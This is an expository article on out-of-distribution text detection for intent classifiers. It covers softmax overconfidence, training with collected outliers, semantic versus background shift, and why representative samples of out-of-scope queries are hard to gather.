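# Why Out-of-Distribution Text Is Hard to Sample, and What That Does to Classifiers Trained to Detect It

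## What is out-of-distribution text, and how is a classifier trained to spot it?

A text classifier sorts text into a fixed set of categories. A bank's chat assistant, for example, uses one to assign each customer message to an *intent*, which is something the customer wants done, such as checking a balance, moving money into savings or reporting a lost card. The assistant then acts on that intent. The developers choose the list of intents in advance, but customers can type anything, including "how are my sports teams doing". No intent on the list fits that message, and the right response is to say so. A plain classifier can't do that because it can only output intents on the list, so the assistant may reply with an account balance.

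For this assistant, the sports question is *out-of-distribution* (OOD) text because it comes from a different source than the text the developers trained the classifier to handle. Requests about balances and cards are *in-distribution* (ID) text. An *OOD detector* separates the two, so that the assistant answers requests about cards and declines questions about sport. One way to build a detector is to collect examples of OOD text and train on them. Researchers disagree about how well that can work, given how many kinds of OOD text there are.

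The sports question comes from Larson, Mahendran and colleagues' *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (2019). Their dataset, now usually called CLINC150, has 22,500 short queries covering 150 intents, including banking requests, and 1,200 *out-of-scope queries*, which match no supported intent. They point out that such queries are inevitable because most users do not know exactly what a system can do.

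### Why the classifier answers anyway

The assistant's mistake follows from the *closed-world assumption* that every class in the test data also appeared in training. *DOC* (2017), a paper on document classification, defines the assumption this way and cites Fei and Liu's *Breaking the Closed World Assumption in Text Classification* (2016) for it. Many text systems still make this assumption, according to *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems* (2026).

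One might hope that the classifier would at least give the sports question a low probability for every intent. With 150 intents it could, by spreading its probability thinly over all of them, but nothing in ordinary training requires it to. A neural classifier computes a raw score $f_k$ for each of its $K$ categories and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{e^{f_1} + \dots + e^{f_K}}$$

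These probabilities add up to 1 whatever the input. If a toy assistant with three intents gives the sports question raw scores of 4 for "balance", 1 for "transfer" and 0 for "lost card", softmax gives "balance" a probability of 94%. That number reflects only how much higher "balance" scored than the other two intents, not whether any of the three is a good fit.

Real classifiers behave this way too. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its top probability averaged 91%. They also trained a news classifier on six subjects and gave it stories on two others, where the top probability averaged 72%. But in a random pair of one story on a familiar subject and one on an unfamiliar subject, the familiar one had the higher top probability 92% of the time.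 *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) likewise finds that softmax confidence does moderately well at picking out OOD inputs, though no obvious mechanism explains why. So the top probability ranks inputs from familiar to strange fairly well, even though it is a poor measure of how far to trust an answer.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a theorem about networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network is linear within each of a finite number of regions. Scaling an input up in almost any direction eventually moves it into a region that stretches to infinity. There the gaps between the raw scores keep growing, and softmax turns a growing gap into a probability that approaches 1. The proof requires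 inputs that can grow without limit, and Hein and colleagues note that pixel values can't. A chat message can't either, because it is a short string of words from a finite vocabulary, so for text the measurements matter more than the theorem.

### Definitions

Lang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) define the problem in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP*. Let $\mathcal{X}$ be the set of possible texts and $\{1, \dots, K\}$ the known categories. The training set is a sample from a joint distribution $P_{\text{train}}(X, Y)$, which gives the probability of each pairing of a text with a label and so covers both what customers tend to write and what they mean by it. At test time there is one more label, $K+1$, for any text that belongs to none of the known categories. The task is to learn, from a training sample that contains only the first $K$ labels, a function that makes as few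 errors as possible over all $K+1$.

We call $K+1$ a class for convenience. For the bank, it includes sport, cookery, tax law, song lyrics and insults, which have nothing in common except that they aren't on the bank's list.

Most of the literature calls a text out of distribution (OOD) when its true label is not among the known ones, which is known as *semantic shift*. The term could also cover *background shift*, a change of style or source, such as a balance request in unfamiliar slang. *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers* (Zhou, Liu and Chen, 2021) starts from this broader sense and then narrows it to semantic shift. Tasks without categories, such as summarisation, need another definition. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) defines a text as OOD if its probability density under the ID distribution falls below some small number $\epsilon$.

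### Scores, thresholds and metrics

A detector gives each text $x$ an OOD score $s(x)$ and rejects the text if the score exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The simplest score is 1 minus the top softmax probability. In the toy example, the sports question scores 0.06, so the detector would accept it at almost any threshold a developer might choose.

Two metrics are the most widely used. One, the *AUROC*, is the probability that a random outlier (a single OOD example) gets a higher OOD score than a random ID text, with ties counting half. Suppose three ID texts score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and two outliers score 0.4 and 0.9. The outlier scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 83%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

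AUROC is calculated without choosing a threshold, but a working assistant has to use one. *FPR95*, the false positive rate at 95% true positives, is the share of OOD text accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID text. Suppose the bank's assistant uses this threshold and gets 10,000 messages a day, of which 300 are OOD. If its FPR95 is 20%, it wrongly accepts 60 OOD messages a day and rejects 485 legitimate ones.

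Papers differ in which class they call "positive", and FPR95 depends on that choice. Zhou and colleagues, who call the metric FAR95, treat ID text as positive and report the share of outliers that the detector accepts, as in the bank example. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, treat outliers as positive, so their figure is the share of ID text wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of outliers.

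The difference between the two can be large. Suppose a detector scores 94% of outliers above every ID text and the other 6% below every ID text. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ID text, it also accepts 6% of outliers. To catch 95% of outliers, it has to reject all the ID text, so its false-alarm rate is 100%. Its AUROC is 94% under either convention because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel show, swapping the positive class and reversing the scores does not change it.

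From here on, a high score means OOD. FPR95 is the share of outliers a detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID text. The false-alarm rate is the share of ID text a detector rejects. Recall on outliers is the share of outliers a detector rejects at the threshold its developers picked.

### Training with labelled outliers

Suppose the bank's developers have gathered a few hundred out-of-scope queries. The most direct way to use them is to add an extra class. The developers label these queries $K+1$, add them to the training set, and train an ordinary classifier on it. The classifier then outputs $K+1$ probabilities instead of $K$, and the last one serves as the OOD score. Larson and colleagues did this by adding a 151st intent.

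A separate binary classifier trains on the same texts, but with all 150 intents labeled "in" and the outliers labeled "out". It outputs the probability that a text is OOD. Messages classified as "in" go to a second classifier, which picks the intent.

Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a scheme they call *outlier exposure*, which leaves the list of outputs as it was. The outliers enter through a penalty in the training loss:

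$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \text{ID}}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \text{outliers}}\left[H(\mathcal{U}; p(x'))\right]$$

The left-hand term is the usual classification loss, which falls as the classifier gives the correct category a higher probability. In the right-hand term, $H$ is the cross-entropy between the classifier's probabilities and the uniform distribution $\mathcal{U}$, and $\lambda$ is the weight of this penalty (1.0 in the paper's text experiments). The penalty is smallest when the classifier spreads its probability evenly, or about 0.7% for each of 150 intents. After this training, the highest probability for the sports question should be low enough for the simple softmax score to detect it.

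Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) proved in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* that, with ideal training, the extra-class and binary-classifier methods rank inputs identically. The confidence penalty ranks them somewhat differently because its score also depends on how clearly an input belongs to one known category. In the paper's image experiments, all of these methods performed about equally well under the same training conditions.

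Results on CLINC150 show that the task is hard and that training on a small set of outliers doesn't always work better than training on none. Larson and colleagues tried several classifiers, of which BERT, a pretrained language model, was the most accurate on supported intents. BERT with an extra class for outliers had a recall of 40.3% on out-of-scope queries when trained with 100 outliers, and 59.2% with 250. A binary BERT classifier trained on the 250 outliers had a recall of 46.5%. Applying a threshold to BERT's top probability gave a recall of 52.3% without training the classifier on any outliers, although they did use some to choose the threshold.

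Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, found much the same with RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. Trained with an extra class for out-of-scope queries, it had a recall of 58.1% on them. Their figures imply that about 98% of the queries it rejected really were out of scope, so its main problem was rejecting too few. That might be because the training outliers lacked variety, or because they made up only 250 of the 15,250 training queries. Claude Haiku, a general-purpose language model given only the list of intents and the option to answer "out of scope", had a recall of 85.6%, but it was less accurate than RoBERTa on supported requests (89.2% against 96.0%).

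*ID-only detectors* are trained without labelled outliers. They model the known categories and reject text that lies too far from them. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method* (Xu, Kang and Lü, 2026), for example, draws boundaries around clusters of known intents. Developers of these detectors don't have to decide which outliers to collect, but they also can't use real outliers to help set the boundary.

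### The objection to collecting outliers

In their introduction, Zhou and colleagues object to training on both ID and OOD data, as outlier exposure and the work of Larson and colleagues do, because OOD instances "reside in an unbounded feature space". Developers usually don't know which OOD instances will appear in use, so it is hard to choose which to train on, and in many settings none are available. Zhou and colleagues instead propose a method that uses only ID data and trains a classifier to pull texts of the same category together and push different categories apart.

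Lang and colleagues grant that detectors trained on labelled outliers usually perform well. But they argue that "the infinite compositions of language" make it impractical to collect OOD text for every unseen case, and that a small subset may bring "serious selection bias issues" and so hurt the detector's performance on new text. *Selection bias* is error caused by choosing examples in a way that makes some kinds more likely to be included than others. For example, a developer inventing out-of-scope queries will probably think of sport and the weather long before medieval history.

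The survey cites Zhou and colleagues when it names the lack of representative OOD data as a major challenge, so the two papers are not independent evidence of the problem. However, *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) still gives this lack as a reason to generate outliers with a language model instead of collecting them. Hofmann and colleagues list it among the limitations of their own detector, because the choice of training outliers determines the shape of the boundary, which may be wrong for the outliers that arrive later.

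It helps to separate three claims that the objection runs together.

1. Nobody can collect a representative sample of OOD text, meaning one in which each kind of text appears about as often as the detector will meet it.
2. Training on an arbitrary subset biases the detector towards the kinds of text in that subset.
3. This bias makes the detector worse at catching kinds of text that the subset lacked.

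Even if out-of-distribution text is hard to sample, that may not harm the detector. Suppose the bank trains a detector using questions about sport and weather as outliers, and a customer then asks how long to boil an egg. If the detector learned the features that mark a banking request, it will reject the question despite never having seen a cookery outlier. But it may accept the question as banking if it learned the vocabulary of sport and weather instead. Both detectors would do equally well on sport and weather, so the bank would not find out which one it had until cookery questions came in.

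The claim about harm also needs a baseline. A detector trained on a skewed sample of outliers will presumably do worse than one trained on a perfect sample, but if the claim about sampling is right, no developer can get a perfect sample. The comparison that matters to a developer is with a detector trained on no outliers, which the detector trained on a skewed sample could still outperform.

Neither paper tests this. Zhou and colleagues compared twelve configurations, all trained only on ID text, so their experiments cannot show what effect a collected set of outliers would have had. Lang and colleagues wrote a survey with no new experiments, and their passage on selection bias cites no experiments by others. Hendrycks and colleagues had already reported the opposite in 2018. In their experiments, what a classifier learned from one set of outliers carried over to outliers from sources it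 had never seen.

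## Where does the line between in-distribution and out-of-distribution text fall?

Whether a text counts as an outlier depends on what the classifier is for. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) gives "Who was the first American in space?" as an outlier for a sentiment classifier, which judges whether a text is positive or negative. The same sentence is ordinary input for a classifier that sorts questions by type. The paper also treats "What is in my bank accounts?" as an outlier for a classifier whose intents all concern transfers, though the question would be ordinary input for an assistant with a balance intent.

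So the wording alone doesn't make a sentence an outlier. Somebody has to draw a line, and researchers have drawn it in several places.

### Semantic and background shift

Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, split the features of a text $x$ into two parts, semantic features $\phi_s(x)$ and background features $\phi_b(x)$. For a film review, the semantic features include words of praise or complaint, and the background features include the film's genre. What separates them is their relation to the category $y$:

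$$p(\phi_b \mid y) = p(\phi_b), \qquad p(\phi_s \mid y) \neq p(\phi_s)$$

A review's semantic features, $\phi_s$, depend statistically on whether it is positive or negative, while its background features, $\phi_b$, are independent of that label. Semantic shift is a change in the distribution of $\phi_s$ between training and use, and background shift is a change in the distribution of $\phi_b$. Moving from film reviews to book reviews is a background shift, because people praise both in much the same words but "book" replaces "movie". A flight-booking system that receives a request for meal vouchers faces a semantic shift. When both shifts occur at once, Arora and colleagues classify the case by the more prominent one.

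Zhou and colleagues reach a similar division without mentioning features, by asking whether a text's label is new or only its source.

The feature definition has a consequence for detectors. Some detectors use the classifier's confidence, as the simple softmax score does. Others use *density estimation*: they fit a language model to the ID text and flag any text that is improbable under that model. By Bayes' rule, a classifier's probabilities satisfy

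$$p(y \mid x) \propto p(\phi_b \mid y)\, p(\phi_s \mid y)\, p(y) \propto p(\phi_s \mid y)\, p(y)$$

The background term drops out because it is the same for every category. A background shift therefore can't change an ideal classifier's confidence, whereas semantic and background shifts both affect the density $p(x) = p(\phi_s)\,p(\phi_b)$.

This derivation requires the two sets of features to be independent within each category, but in language they aren't always. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) gives the example "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a review of software and praise in a review of mascara. The meaning of the semantic phrase here depends on the background. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that their clean split is a simplification.

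They tested the prediction on 14 pairs of English datasets, two with semantic shift and twelve with background shift. For confidence they fine-tuned RoBERTa on the ID data, and for density they fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model of about the same size. Five of the pairs show the pattern:

| ID data | Outliers | Shift | AUROC, density | AUROC, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, 5 most common topics | News, 36 other topics | Semantic | 60.2% | 78.9% |
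| DBPedia (Wikipedia), 4 classes | DBPedia, 10 other classes | Semantic | 75.4% | 88.8% |
| SST-2 (short film reviews) | Yelp (business reviews) | Background | 98.7% | 57.5% |
| IMDB (long film reviews) | Yelp (business reviews) | Background | 77.9% | 67.1% |
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | RTE (sentence pairs) | Background | 68.0% | 76.5% |

Density did better than confidence on eleven of the twelve background pairs, and confidence did better on both semantic pairs. Two pairs are weak evidence, but a follow-up experiment supports the same conclusion about semantic shift. When Arora and colleagues moved news topics from ID to OOD in steps of ten, the confidence detector improved as more topics moved. Larger models narrowed the gap on background shift. On the IMDB–Yelp pair, confidence rose from 67.1% to 74.5% with a bigger RoBERTa, perhaps because the larger classifier picks up some background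 features too. A bigger GPT-2 scored 75.5%.

To estimate the best achievable result, they also trained a simple word-count classifier on labelled outliers from the same source as the test outliers. It scored above 96% on every background pair, so a change of source alters the vocabulary enough for even a crude model to learn the difference from examples. On the news topics it scored only 72.0%, below the confidence detector, which was trained without outliers. A stronger model might have done better, but new topics within the same kind of news are evidently harder to learn from word counts than a change of source.

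### Near and far

Liu and colleagues also sort outliers by distance. *Far OOD* text comes from a different domain than the ID text, like the astronaut question. *Near OOD* text comes from the same domain but belongs to other classes, like the balance question sent to the transfer classifier. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026) uses almost the same definitions, and its experiments show that whether a text is near or far depends on the ID dataset it is compared with. Queries from CLINC150 are far OOD when the ID data is 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussion posts, and near OOD when the ID data is other intents from CLINC150.

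Detection scores depend heavily on how far the OOD text is from the ID data. Liu and colleagues used the internal representations of LLaMA, a family of large language models, to measure this distance for each text, without fine-tuning the models. On far OOD text, the AUROC was at least 99% for every model size. On near OOD text, it ranged from about 90% to 96%, and the smallest model had an FPR95 of 57% in the banking test.

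*Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) found a wider gap with RoBERTa. With 20 Newsgroups as ID data, one distance measure applied to the pretrained model had an AUROC of at least 99% against seven other datasets. When the known and unseen topics came from the same news source, that measure scored 55.0%, barely above chance. Another distance measure scored 81.6%, and fine-tuning on the known topics raised the first one to 87.7%. A developer who tested only on far outliers could easily have missed this weakness.

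### Labels, domains and abilities

Dialogue researchers often draw the line by what a system can do. Ma and Makino (2023), in *Self Data Augmentation for Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogues*, define the *domain* of a dialogue as its subject or topic, and the *scope* of a chatbot as its capability. A dialogue is in scope if the chatbot can understand it. Two relations follow:

$$\text{in-scope} \subseteq \text{in-domain}, \qquad \text{out-of-domain} \subseteq \text{out-of-scope}$$

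The second relation restates the first for the complements. If every dialogue that a chatbot understands is about finance, then it won't understand a dialogue about anything else. A perfect finance chatbot would understand everything in its domain, so the in-scope and in-domain sets would be equal. A real one doesn't understand everything, so some questions are in domain but out of scope, such as a question about mortgages sent to an assistant with no mortgage intent. Ma and Makino criticise an earlier method of generating outliers for missing these cases, because it borrowed sentences from an outside corpus and its dialogues were generally out of domain.

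They abbreviate out-of-domain as OOD, which readers may confuse with out-of-distribution. The mortgage question is in domain, but it is out of distribution in the usual sense because it fits no known category.

The label set can also differ from what the system can do. "What's my balance at my other bank?" arguably fits the balance intent, but the assistant has no access to the other bank. Conversely, an assistant built on a large language model could explain how long to boil an egg, but the bank may not want it to. Shaheen and Mendelson treat scope as something the provider assigns to each agent, and they want a gate that rejects or reroutes every request outside it. Ma and Makino's first relation then holds only if "scope" means what the provider permits, because the model can interpret plenty of text unrelated to finance.

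Which outliers matter most depends on what users send. Arora and colleagues leave out texts meant for a different task, reasoning that users usually know what a system is for. Larson and colleagues argued that users don't know exactly what it can do. Both can be true, since a customer who knows they are writing to a bank may still not know that its assistant can't discuss mortgages. If that is the typical case, most real outliers are in domain and close to in-distribution text, where detectors do worst.

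### Five hard cases

The table applies the three lines to texts that strain them. A "no" puts the text outside the line in that column.

| Text and classifier | Does a known category apply? | Is the domain familiar? | Can the system handle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We watched this movie last night", sent to a positive/negative classifier | No | Yes | No |
| A restaurant review, sent to a film-review classifier | Yes | No | Usually |
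| A balance request in dialect or with typing errors | Yes | By topic yes, by style no | Depends on the model |
| "Move £50 to savings and tell me who won the match" | To half of it | For half of it | Not as a whole |
| "My rainy-day pot could use another fifty", when no training example put it that way | Yes | Yes | Depends on the model |

Zhou and colleagues use the neutral sentence about the movie as an example of an input to reject, but it would become in-distribution if the developers added a "neutral" category. A density detector would probably accept the sentence, because film reviews are full of similar ones. A confidence-based detector is more likely to reject it, since a good binary classifier should give each class about 50%. However, an ordinary film review that praises the acting and pans the script may also get 50%. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong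 Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object to confusing high uncertainty with being OOD.

Arora and colleagues would call the restaurant review a background shift, but it is in-distribution if the criterion is the label set. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Text Classification* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2023) gives two other criteria: whether the text's vocabulary or language is outside the target distribution, and whether the model performs significantly worse on it. These criteria can conflict. Restaurant reviews introduce new words for dishes and waiters, but the classifier that Arora and colleagues trained on IMDB was 95.5% accurate on film reviews and 95.4% accurate on Yelp. A detector that rejected the Yelp reviews would mostly discard correct predictions. The performance criterion can also give a different result when the datasets are swapped, since a classifier trained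 on Yelp lost 5.0 points on IMDB.

Arora and colleagues suggest that for background shift it may be better to adapt the classifier than to detect the shift. This makes sense for sentiment, but accepting text from a new source isn't always safe. Their classifier trained on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs from image captions, lost 22.6 points on RTE.

Researchers who share a definition can still disagree about typing errors. Arora and colleagues class them as background shift, because a misspelt word doesn't change the right answer. In *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) use the same split into semantic and background features but class edits that create unseen words as semantic shift. They seem to be considering what the model receives rather than what a human reader would understand, since a model may no longer recognise a misspelt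 "wonderful" as praise. When Arora and colleagues tested sentence pairs with one misspelt word, neither detector did much better than chance. Density had an AUROC of 43.9% and confidence 57.7%.

Whether a message in dialect is in domain depends on how "domain" is defined. Ma and Makino define a domain by topic, so a request for a bank balance is in domain even when it is written in dialect. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* uses the word for style as well as topic, and lists text in African-American English and in Standard American English as examples of different domains. If a bank collected dialect messages as outliers, it would be training its assistant to turn away customers whose requests the assistant supports. Arora and colleagues also warn that someone could use a detector of background shift to discriminate against demographic groups.

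The message with two requests doesn't clearly fit the usual formulation, which gives each text one label. Half of it fits a known category, so a literal reading keeps it out of the extra class $K+1$ and makes it in-distribution. Ma and Makino judge a dialogue as a whole, and count it as out of scope even if its first few turns are in scope. If their rule were extended to single messages, this message would be an outlier. But a developer who labelled many such messages as outliers would also teach the detector that "move £50 to savings" is a sign of an outlier.

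Whether the rainy-day message is OOD depends on what "distribution" means. If it means everything customers might write when they want a transfer, the message is in-distribution and the training set happened to lack it. If it means the training sample, almost every new message is OOD, which can't be the intended meaning. In practice, a detector has only the sample to work from, so it has to estimate how far the distribution extends beyond it and can wrongly flag an odd phrasing as OOD. Li, Lu and colleagues raise this objection to detectors that measure distance in a model's feature space, because a text can lie far from the training examples and still be in-distribution.

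### Which training distribution?

For a classifier built on a pretrained language model, "the training distribution" could mean the task data or the much larger body of text, often from the web, that the model learned from first. A sports question is OOD relative to the bank's task data, but web text contains plenty about sports. Shaheen and Mendelson write that training on such broad data has made the boundary between ID and OOD "blurry".

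Uppaal and colleagues use a convention that defines in-distribution (ID) text by the downstream dataset of interest, not by the pretraining data. This determines the labels in a benchmark, but the pretraining data still affects the classifier's behaviour. For example, a misspelt balance request may be missing from a bank's examples but common on the web, in which case the classifier has a good chance of classifying it correctly.

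Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, build this into the definition. A modern model goes through several training stages, such as pretraining, fine-tuning on instructions and further training on human preferences, each with its own data distribution $\mathcal{D}^{(k)}$. An input $x$ is OOD with respect to stage $k$ if it is unlikely under that stage's distribution, for example if

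$$p_{\mathcal{D}^{(k)}}(x) < \tau_k$$

for some threshold $\tau_k$. It is OOD for the model overall if it is OOD for some stage that matters to the task. Wang and colleagues give the example of a coding instruction in an unusual format, which can be ID for pretraining and OOD for instruction tuning. If the model then fails, it has failed to follow the instruction, and the cause isn't a lack of knowledge about code. The definition is clearer than talk of a single distribution, but someone still has to choose the threshold and decide which stages matter.

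Outsiders often can't check what a model was pretrained on, because developers don't disclose the data. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* uses the category "assumed shift" for studies that assume training and test data differ without verifying it, sometimes because the researchers had no access to the training data. In *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), researchers got around this by training a small model from scratch on simple stories written by GPT-4, which should contain no typing errors, and then adding errors to a chosen share of the words. These errors were OOD for that model, but they wouldn't be for a model trained on the web.

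*OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, goes further and calls category-based definitions of OOD inadequate for models trained on open-world data, because no one can list the categories such a model has learned. That argument has less force for a classifier with a fixed list of intents, because the bank can still say which requests are on its list, whatever its model was trained on. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the compatible point that broad pretraining leaves many target domains "less exotic", but the task rule or the safety policy can still change.

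*Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) proposes detecting out-of-distribution text by the ratio of its probability under a fine-tuned model to its probability under the original pretrained one. Fine-tuning on bank messages should make a balance request much more probable but raise the probability of a sports question very little, so the ratio separates them even if both were common in pretraining.

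A model that works only from a prompt has no training data for the task. When Rodrigues and Vas tested Claude Haiku this way, the list of intents in the prompt determined which text counted as in-distribution, so editing that list would have moved the line.

### Two teams, two sets of outliers

Suppose two teams collect OOD examples for the same bank assistant. The first team counts a question as OOD if it fits none of the assistant's labels. It collects mortgage questions, requests for features the assistant lacks and some questions about sport, and it keeps misspelt balance requests as ID examples. The second team counts any text unlike the bank's own chat logs as OOD. It collects news stories, film reviews and posts from a money forum, some of which ask how to check a balance. The two collections would have little in common. The teams would also give the forum posts about checking a balance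 opposite labels, so one detector would learn to accept them and the other to reject them. Collecting more text would not resolve the disagreement, because the teams are sampling from different populations.

Published benchmarks disagree in the same way. Liu and colleagues do not count IMDB as OOD for a classifier trained on SST-2, since both are sentiment datasets. Uppaal and colleagues treat the reverse pair, with IMDB as ID and SST-2 as OOD, as a case of background shift. Their pretrained detector rejected 99.6% of SST-2 reviews at a threshold that accepted 95% of IMDB reviews. That is a nearly perfect score under their definition, but by Liu and colleagues' reasoning the detector should have accepted the SST-2 reviews too.

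## Why is a representative sample of out-of-distribution text so hard to collect?

Suppose the two teams agree to count a message as OOD whenever it fits none of the assistant's labels. They can now tell which messages belong in the collection, but not how many of each kind to include. Mortgage questions might make up half of it or a twentieth, and either collection would fit the definition.

### Representative of what?

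A sample can only be representative of some population. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (2022) compares several definitions of a representative sample and notes that they leave open what the target population is and which of its characteristics the sample has to match.

The population of ID text is fairly clear, since it is what customers write when they want something on the bank's list. OOD text is defined only by what it excludes. If $A$ is the set of texts that fit a known category, OOD text is the complement, $\mathcal{X} \setminus A$. This set contains questions about mortgages, cricket and tax law, but the definition doesn't specify whether cricket makes up 1% or 10% of OOD text. Someone has to choose a probability distribution to fix those proportions, and infinitely many distributions fit the same set.

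Giving every text the same probability doesn't solve this. If texts can be any length, there are infinitely many of them, and their probabilities can't add up to 1 if they are all equal. The total would be infinite if each probability were positive, and zero if each were zero. A uniform distribution does exist if length is limited. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) notes that some classic anomaly detectors implicitly assume one, as a default when the developer knows nothing about the anomalies. But a random string of words is almost always gibberish, like "carpet seven although Norway melt". A detector trained on such strings would learn to reject gibberish, which most customers don't send.

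The bank cares about a much narrower population, the messages that customers will send and that fit no intent, or $P_{\text{test}}(X \mid Y = K+1)$ in the notation of Lang and colleagues. A sample could match this distribution, but customers create it by using the assistant, so there is nothing to sample before launch. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) also points out that nobody can demonstrate that a sample represents a population whose distribution is unknown. Even if the bank got a representative set by luck, it would have no way of knowing.

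### Size is not the main obstacle

Like Lang and colleagues, other researchers attribute the difficulty to size. *HINT3* (Arora, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2020) describes training data that experts wrote for three commercial chatbots. The experts wrote no out-of-scope queries, mainly because "the universe of such queries is infinitely big". *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (Zaera, Popa and colleagues, 2025) and *Contextual Out-of-Domain Utterance Handling with Counterfeit Data Augmentation* (Lee and Shalyminov, 2019) describe the variety of such queries in similar terms.

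A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10{,}000^{10} = 10^{40}$ strings of ten words. Even if only one in a billion billion of them made sense, that would leave $10^{22}$ sensible strings.

But in-distribution text is vast too. A single template for a transfer request, with 50 possible openings, 10 verbs, 10,000 amounts and 20 pairs of accounts, produces 100 million different messages. Larson and colleagues nevertheless needed only 100 training queries for each intent in CLINC150. BERT trained on those queries assigned 96.9% of supported test queries to the right intent, and 96.4% when trained on only 50 queries per intent.

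Opinion polls work for a similar reason. If a fraction $p$ of a large population has some property, a random sample of $n$ members estimates that fraction with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The formula for sampling error does not include the size of the population. If 30% of the bank's OOD messages concern mortgages, a random sample of 1,000 OOD messages will usually give an estimate within about three percentage points of that figure, whether customers could write a million different messages or $10^{40}$. But the formula assumes that the sample is random, and drawing a random sample requires a source of OOD messages.

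Before launch, developers can simulate in-distribution text by giving people a goal, such as "you want to move money into savings", and asking what they would type. The equivalent instruction for out-of-distribution text is "you want something else", so either each writer or the developers must choose what that something is.

Imitating customers doesn't work perfectly even for ID text. When Arora, Chaturvedi and colleagues tested BERT on real messages to the three chatbots, its accuracy on supported requests was between 58.5% and 83.6%, well below its accuracy on CLINC150. ID text is still easier to sample than OOD text, because the developer may get the phrasing wrong but at least knows which intents to cover.

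### Rarity

Once the assistant launches, its traffic is a source of outliers, but they are mixed in with all the other messages. *Deep Active Learning for Anomaly Detection* (2018) treats such traffic as a mixture of normal and anomalous data, and argues that even someone who knew the mixture completely could not identify the anomalies without first assuming something about them. Some algorithms learn from unlabelled traffic, but a developer who wants labelled outliers needs people to read the messages.

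If a fraction $\lambda$ of traffic is OOD, finding $m$ outliers means labelling about $m/\lambda$ messages. At 2%, finding 1,000 outliers requires about 50,000 labels, which would take 139 hours at ten seconds each. Zaera and colleagues labelled 6,492 real utterances by hand for a deployed dialogue system. At 2%, a set of that size would contain about 130 outliers.

Labelling mistakes also matter more when outliers are rare. Of the 50,000 messages, 49,000 are ID. If the annotators wrongly mark 2% of those as OOD, they add 980 false outliers to the 1,000 real ones, and about half of the collected outliers train the detector to reject legitimate requests. Annotators of the HINT3 messages agreed only 73% to 80% of the time, although much of their disagreement was about which of two overlapping intents applied.

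The 2% rate is only an illustration, and some systems have far more outliers. The HINT3 test sets contain the first messages that users sent to the three chatbots over 15 days:

| Chatbot | Messages | Out of scope | Share | Labels needed for 1,000 outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mattress shop | 397 | 166 | 42% | about 2,400 |
| Fitness supplements | 991 | 539 | 54% | about 1,800 |
| Online gaming | 983 | 708 | 72% | about 1,400 |

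These shares are somewhat higher than they would be under the definitions used in most OOD research, because the annotators marked every message in mixed languages or a non-Latin script as out of scope, even if it asked for something the chatbot supported. Still, rarity is evidently not always an obstacle. A shop with a busy chatbot might collect a thousand out-of-scope messages in a few weeks.

### The long tail

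A thousand outliers may still cover only some of the kinds that customers send. Suppose the bank sorts its 1,000 outliers into kinds, such as "mortgage rates" or "football scores", and 300 of them turn out to be the only one of their kind. The *missing mass* is the probability that the next outlier will belong to a kind the sample lacks. Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised a simple estimate of it while working on German ciphers in the Second World War. As *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) puts it in words, the estimate is the fraction of the sample made up of elements that appear exactly once:

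$$\hat{M} = \frac{N_1}{n} = \frac{300}{1000} = 30\%$$

This works because 300 of the 1,000 outliers are the only ones of their kind. If we removed one outlier at random, there would be a 30% chance that the other 999 didn't include its kind. An outlier that arrives after 999 others therefore has about a 30% chance of being of a new kind, and the chance for the next one should be almost the same. Maurer (2022), in *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces*, proved that the typical (root-mean-square) error of this estimate is at most $\sqrt{7/n}$, or about 8 percentage points here, whatever the distribution.

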